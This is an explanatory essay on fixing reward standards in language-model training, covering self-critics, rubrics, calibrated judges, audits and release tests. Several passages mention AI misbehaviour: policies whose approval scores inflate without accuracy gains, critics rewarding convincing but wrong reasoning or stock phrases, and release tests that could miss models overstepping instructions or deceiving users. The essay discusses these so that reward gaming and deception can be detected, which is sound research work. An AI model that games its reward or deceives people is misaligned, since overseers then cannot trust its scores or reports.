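Fairness objections to grade quotas don't apply to model training. A student in Mathematics 55 who misses an A because of strong classmates has reason to complain, but a negative advantage doesn't harm a sampled answer. In training, the effect on the next policy matters instead.

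The largest difference is that each year's pupils don't come from the previous year's top scorers. If 20% of pupils write the better of two kinds of essay and receive the A's, about 20% of the next year's pupils may write that kind too. In the selection loop with two candidates, the same preference raised the better kind from 20% to 50% in three rounds. Ranking alone can therefore produce real improvement in a model, whereas in a school it can do so only by changing how people study and teach.

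An examiner with a slight preference for long essays misgrades some pupils every year, but the same preference in a judge makes the policy write longer answers after every update. A self-judge also changes with the policy, whereas an examiner doesn't take on the habits of the pupils who get A's. A model's scores can therefore lose their meaning faster than grades do. The share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses took ten years to rise from 30% to 66%. The approval rate in Zhou's experiment rose by 22 points in two rounds of training, with no gain in accuracy.

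## Ways to fix the standard from outside, and how they fail

Examination boards keep a grade's meaning stable from year to year with secret questions, past results and examiners who remember last year's scripts. Language model developers have their own ways to fix the standard and often combine several. When a task has an answer key or a test suite, they commonly keep that check and add comparisons for whatever it can't measure.

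### Checked answers and compared reasoning

An answer key gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two while training a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The model answers each question eight times. An answer earns 1 for the right option and 1 for the required format. A copy of the model, called the critic, then compares the reasoning in each pair of answers, with access to the recording. Each answer also earns the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, with ties counting as half a win. Every 200 steps, the current version of the model replaces the critic, unless it is less accurate than the old critic on a batch of training questions.

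If the order of the answers doesn't affect the critic's verdicts, the average share of wins is one half, as in any contest. The average total reward can therefore rise only when the model gets more answers right or follows the format more often, so its curve still shows progress, unlike that of a pure contest reward.

The rewards for correctness and for winning contests must be weighted carefully. A wrong answer earns 1 for winning all seven contests, and a right answer that loses all seven earns 1 for being right. If a group contains both and the other six answers are wrong, these two each get an advantage of +0.375. Any larger weight on the contests would put the wrong answer ahead. When all eight answers are wrong, the contests alone decide the update, so the most convincing reasoning becomes more probable even though it led to a wrong answer.

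*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* removes the first risk by comparing coding attempts only with others that had the same test result. The policy is also the judge here. On samples of 200 comparisons, its agreement with a separate model, Kimi K2.5, was mostly around 0.6 to 0.7 macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Agreement declined at later checkpoints, although the trained models kept improving.

The table gives Fan and colleagues' results on MMAU, a test of 1,000 questions about audio.

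| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 74.6% |
| With a frozen outside judge | 75.1% |
| With a self-critic, replaced every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| Every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

The results fit the idea that a critic should be stable and up to date. But each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points and comes from one training run, so noise could easily produce the same pattern. Fan and colleagues also chose the interval of 200 steps on this test, which makes the three other benchmarks fairer. On those, the method beat the answer-only reward by 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points, so the comparisons probably help a little. The case for renewing the critic is weaker, because the frozen judge was a different model and no run kept the starting model as critic throughout.

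The answer key determines which answers are correct, but nothing outside the loop determines what counts as good reasoning. Even the test for a new critic measures how well it answers questions, not how well it judges. After training, 94% of the model's reasoning contained phrases that mark a deduction, compared with 63% under the answer-only reward. The difference could reflect clearer thinking or a critic that rewards such phrases, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that keyword counts measure wording rather than correctness.

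If a rule about the reasoning or the steps can be written as code, the code is the better judge. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises agents for breaking rules on the way to a result, compared a coded rule with a critic from the same model as the policy. On tasks where every attempt failed, the rule worked in every run. The critic caught every violation the rule did, yet training on its verdicts had no effect. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so drift wasn't the cause. *RLVP* attributes the failure to false alarms, which made up about 6% of the critic's verdicts on acceptable behaviour. That rate seems low for such a complete failure, since Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of rewards at random without changing the direction of the update. The false alarms may have followed a pattern, or there may have been few real violations to learn from.

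A reward can also combine rules with model judgements, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), where a model learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A rule can check exact details like an error code, while a judge with a written rubric can credit a prediction that is right in substance but worded differently. The judge can compare the prediction with a record of the real response, but most writing tasks have no such record.

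### A self-judge trained on checkable tasks

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, ranks its own answers on tasks such as creative writing. It first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, it compares its answers in pairs, using general rubrics for qualities such as clarity and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of request. Throughout, Moonshot keeps training the critic, which is the model in its role as judge, on the model's latest answers to problems with known solutions. This should correct the critic if it begins to favour convincing mistakes in mathematics. Moonshot hopes the better judgement carries over to essays and advice.

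The arrangement takes little extra work because training already includes the checkable problems. The rest of the algorithm does little to keep a standard fixed, because it subtracts the group average and its penalty limits only the distance from the previous policy. Moonshot does mix in hand-picked examples to prevent forgetting, and these work somewhat like the reference data in the selection loop.

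In July 2025 Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on people's blind votes. But that ranking reflects all of its training, so it isn't evidence that the critic's skill carried over from mathematics to essays.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, provide some evidence on the related question of whether calibration on one set of answers carries over to others. A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bins by probability, then averaging the gap in each bin between the mean probability and the share of right answers, weighted by bin size. They corrected two judges using labelled mathematics answers, then applied the same corrections to other answers. The first judge is a "decision model", trained to output probabilities, and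 the second is its base model, read in the ordinary way. The table shows each judge's calibration error before and after the correction.

| Answers judged | Decision model | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
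| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The correction from mathematics helped one judge on all four kinds of answer and harmed the other on all four. So a correction can carry over, but a developer can't assume it will. Even the better judge remained poor at grading code. Before the correction, only 74% of the programs it rated above 0.9 were correct, probably because reading a program doesn't reveal every case in which it fails.

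Kimi K2's critic only has to rank answers, which is easier than giving true probabilities. All four tasks in the table also have checkable answers, and no one could have filled it in otherwise. Testing whether a critic trained on mathematics judges essays well requires human judgements of essays. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that Kimi K2 came without figures on whether its judge's scores are calibrated, as did DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two newer models whose training relies on rubric-guided judging.

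Practice on mathematics also can't repair a fault in the rubric, because a perfectly consistent critic would only enforce the fault more reliably. Kimi K2's rules, for example, forbid an answer to open with praise for the user or to explain why it is a good answer. They also discourage hedges such as "I might be wrong", and Moonshot concedes that the model may overstate its certainty as a result.

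### Written rubrics and pass marks

A rubric can at least stay the same throughout training. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had a language model write weighted criteria for each of 13,000 prompts before the policy produced any answers. Another model turned explicit limits, such as a maximum length, into code. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, for 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the whole answer a score. For a prompt with coded limits, the reward is

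R = (rubric score + share of code checks passed + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

All the scores run from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the overall impression, which shrinks during training.

With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 83.4% to 86.5% on IFEval and from 29.4% to 35.9% on IFBench, two tests where code can check whether an answer meets the requirements. Its creative-writing score rose much more, from 59.4 to 79.8, but a model grades that test. The rubrics are written once and can be reused for every later answer to the same prompt.

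However, the reward is a weighted average, so high scores on some parts can offset a failure on another. Suppose α is 1 and the prompt sets a word limit. A fluent answer that ignores the limit might score 0.9 on the rubric, 0 on the code check and 0.9 overall, for a reward of 0.60. A weaker answer that keeps to the limit might score 0.4, 1 and 0.3 on the same measures, for a reward of 0.57. Training would therefore favour the answer that broke the limit. If quality should never outweigh a requirement, that requirement needs its own threshold, like the cost limit in Safe RLHF.

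Moonshot used a real pass mark at an earlier stage of training Kimi K2. It generated many examples of agents using tools, had a judge check each against the task's rubric, and kept only those that met the success criteria. If every attempt at a task failed, the task contributed no examples.

Even a fixed rubric doesn't determine who passes. *OmniaBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, gave five judge models the same rubric and the same records of agents at work. The judges agreed well on total scores and on which attempts were better, but only moderately, after correcting for chance, on whether an attempt met a single criterion. Disagreements on separate criteria partly cancel in a total, so the total still works for ranking. But when passing depends on one mandatory criterion, no other scores can offset a disagreement, so changing the judge can change the standard even if the rubric stays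 the same.

Some developers give up absolute scores. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, argue that a rubric score has no stable anchor when a prompt has no reference answer. They have the judge compare every pair of answers on each criterion and use the win rates for training. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 56.1 for the best method that scored answers separately and 61.8 for the best earlier method based on contests between answers. Training and testing used the same judge, so the gains may be partly specific to that judge.

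The method also gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. This makes sense for training, because a criterion on which all the answers tie can't guide an update. But if all eight answers to a medical question leave out a necessary warning, the judge declares a tie on that criterion in every pair, and the criterion drops out of the reward. The warning is still in the rubric, but that group's update doesn't push the policy to include it.

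### Criteria that change while the goal stays fixed

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *When the Critic Falls Behind* that a fixed list of criteria becomes less useful as an agent improves, since old failures disappear and new ones emerge. Their system, RuHarness, rewrites the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model) rather than training the model.

In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system turns recurring failures into criteria. A judge then marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Criteria that help explain current failures guide the next changes to the harness. A criterion becomes dormant when its failure stops occurring, and can return if the failure does. The system retires criteria that stay uninformative.

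The agent still has to complete the same kinds of task, and each benchmark's own evaluator, rather than any of these criteria, determines whether it succeeds. The system accepts a new harness only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than five percentage points, and a third set of tasks is reserved for the final results. On that third set, the average score of an agent using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 44.2 to 53.7, while the best competing method reached 49.2. With GLM-4.7-Flash, it rose from 24.5 to 38.0, compared with 32.7 for the best competing method.

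The criteria can change freely because they only help to find improvements, and the fixed tasks determine whether something is an improvement. This division of labour works well because the tasks come with trusted evaluators. A developer who let the criteria change and also used them as the reward would no longer have a fixed standard. The validation set also becomes less reliable with use, because every round picks the best of up to three candidates on the same tasks and some will win by luck. The final results don't suggest serious overfitting, though, because the Qwen agent gained slightly more on the unseen tasks (9.5 points) than on those it had practised (7.8).

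### Judges that give true probabilities

With a calibrated judge, a reward of 0.8 would have a meaning outside the group, so a developer could set a pass mark in advance and track progress by the average reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how well this holds up as the policy changes. They work for FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model, so they had an interest in the outcome.

The decision model has 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that an answer is correct, without seeing the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor corrected each judge's probabilities with the formula

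corrected probability = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

where p is the raw probability and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written, then froze them. For the decision model, a is 1.036 and b is −0.556, so a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.

They then used the result as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems. The decision model's calibration error was 0.074 over the 25,600 answers in its run, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge in a separate run. Both gave average rewards that were too low. The decision model's stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and the ordinary judge's 9 to 13 points below. Neither gap widened steadily during training, so there was no sign of the inflation Zhou found.

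| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The decision model did as well as the answer key, though each reward was tested in only one run. Its 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is much less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Half the calibration error thus brought little or no extra accuracy. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left little for a better judge to distinguish.

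Subtracting the group average also removes any error a judge makes equally on every answer to a prompt. Calibration therefore matters more when reading the training curve or using a method with a pass mark, such as CoRPO.

The judge was also poorly calibrated on hard problems, where calibration was most needed. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The trained policy scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% after training on the answer key, a difference within the margin of error.

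A change in the share of right answers could explain both the caution and the overconfidence. Of the answers used for the correction, 36% were right. The policy does much better than that on ordinary problems and much worse on hard ones. If the share falls from 36% to 17% and the judge sees the same signs of quality in right and wrong answers as before, an answer that was correctly given a probability of 0.50 should now get only 0.27. Successful training raises the share, so the correction needs repeating as the policy improves. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about a hundred new labels. On code, that many reduced the decision model's error from 0.142 to 0.090, but they haven't tried this on hard mathematics.

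A bigger limitation is that the judge has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, so the results may mainly show that a strong model can help train a weak one. They don't establish that a developer of the strongest models could find a judge that has more knowledge than the policy.

Calibration doesn't determine the pass mark either. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had a small decision model look for unintended side effects in 292 attempts by web agents. Experts had found side effects in 19. The model never gave a probability above 0.425, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed all 19. Its probabilities could still be calibrated, because only 6.5% of the attempts had side effects and the model could barely recognise them, but the threshold was wrong for the purpose. If missing a side effect is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for a calibrated judge is 1/11, or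 about 0.09. That ratio has to come from people who know what the agent might damage.

### Labels and tests kept out of training

Agnihotri and Kapoor could measure the judge's errors because they marked every sampled answer with the answer key and gave that mark no weight in the reward. Where a key exists, this kind of audit takes almost no extra work. Zhou used a hidden key in the same way to detect the rise in unjustified approval, and Shafayat and colleagues used a few held-back problems to decide when to stop. An audit doesn't change what the policy learns, so it helps only if somebody acts on the result.

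Without an answer key, people have to mark the answers, which takes far more work. If about 70% of a model's answers are acceptable, estimating that figure to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 320 labelled answers. The developer then needs another 320 labels for the next checkpoint, because a person's verdict applies only to the answer that person read, whereas a key can mark any new answer.

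Small audits are tempting, but it is easy to read too much into them. In AudioRSI, three people compared the critic's verdicts with their own on four pairs of answers and agreed with all four. A critic that chose at random between the two answers would match them on all four pairs one time in 16. Fan and colleagues rightly call the audit illustrative.

Human graders' standards can also shift, particularly when labelling runs over months and the answers keep improving. Including some old answers in each new batch would help detect this, much as examiners repeat questions across exam papers so that they can compare the scores.

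Fixed test sets avoid the labelling cost but become less reliable when developers use them to make choices. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 75%, and a developer picks the one that scores highest on 500 questions. If the errors are independent, the winner's score will be about three points too high on average. Successive checkpoints tend to miss the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but still comparable to many differences papers report. Scores also vary between runs of the same model. When Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one checkpoint on MATH-500 twice, it scored 74.85% and then 73.90%.

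The remedy is to keep one set for choosing and another for reporting, as RuHarness does, and to make sure neither overlaps with the training data. Agnihotri and Kapoor removed training problems that matched test problems. They also found eight test problems among their calibration data, but leaving these out barely changed the score.

### When almost every answer passes

All these anchors become less informative as the policy gets better. If 90% of answers pass a fixed check, 57% of groups of eight contain both a pass and a failure. At 99%, only 8% do, and the rest produce no gradient. The recorded failures also become less reliable. Suppose 99% of answers deserve to pass, and the judge catches every bad answer but wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. Then about half of the failures it records are mistakes. Stored opponents also stop providing a signal once the policy beats them every time.

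Developers can make a check distinguish between outputs again by making it harder, but they have to decide how. Suppose a rubric for research reports requires three sources, and every report now has them. The next version could require five sources, sources that directly support each claim, or at least one source that disagrees. Testing these on current reports would show which requirement separates the reports best, but not which makes a report more useful. Requiring a table might separate them better than any of the three, even if tables don't make the reports more useful.

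Weng and colleagues deal with this in advance by preferring criteria that still distinguish between broadly acceptable answers. This gives the policy more to learn from, but it also disfavors basic requirements. A criterion that nearly every answer meets, such as not recommending a dangerous dose, does little to tell answers apart, even though it may be the most important one in the rubric.

Fan and colleagues present regularly replacing the critic as a way to raise the standard as the policy improves. Each new critic may well detect finer differences, but nobody has specified the new level of the standard.

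A check that almost every answer passes is still worth running after it stops helping the training. Safety can decline while a model trains on something unrelated, as it did in Absolute Zero, and a developer who has deleted the old check won't see the decline. The dormant criteria in RuHarness are a sensible example to follow, because they have no influence while a problem is absent and take effect again when it returns.

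### Tests before release

A developer can also apply an absolute standard to the finished model. Suppose a company will release a model only if it oversteps its instructions in at most 1% of test tasks, and the finished model does so in 4%. The company then withholds it, even if every earlier version did worse.

A release test can reject every answer it is given, unlike relative grading, which nearly always puts some answer ahead. No baseline cancels the test's threshold, and the policy can't adapt to a test used only once. However, the test comes after the company has paid for the training, and a failure doesn't by itself show the developers which part of the training to change.

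The protection weakens if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Using new test cases for each version stops developers from fitting the model to the cases the previous version failed, but it doesn't prevent a version from passing by luck.

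A company that sets its own standard can lower it under commercial pressure. If the company withholds a model, that is evidence only that it kept to the standard that time.

Any release test can miss rare behaviour. If 1,000 test tasks turn up no deception, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A model that handles a million similar tasks a day might then deceive someone 3,000 times daily. Before seeing the results, the developer has to decide how much deception is tolerable, because afterwards it is easy to choose a limit that the model already meets.
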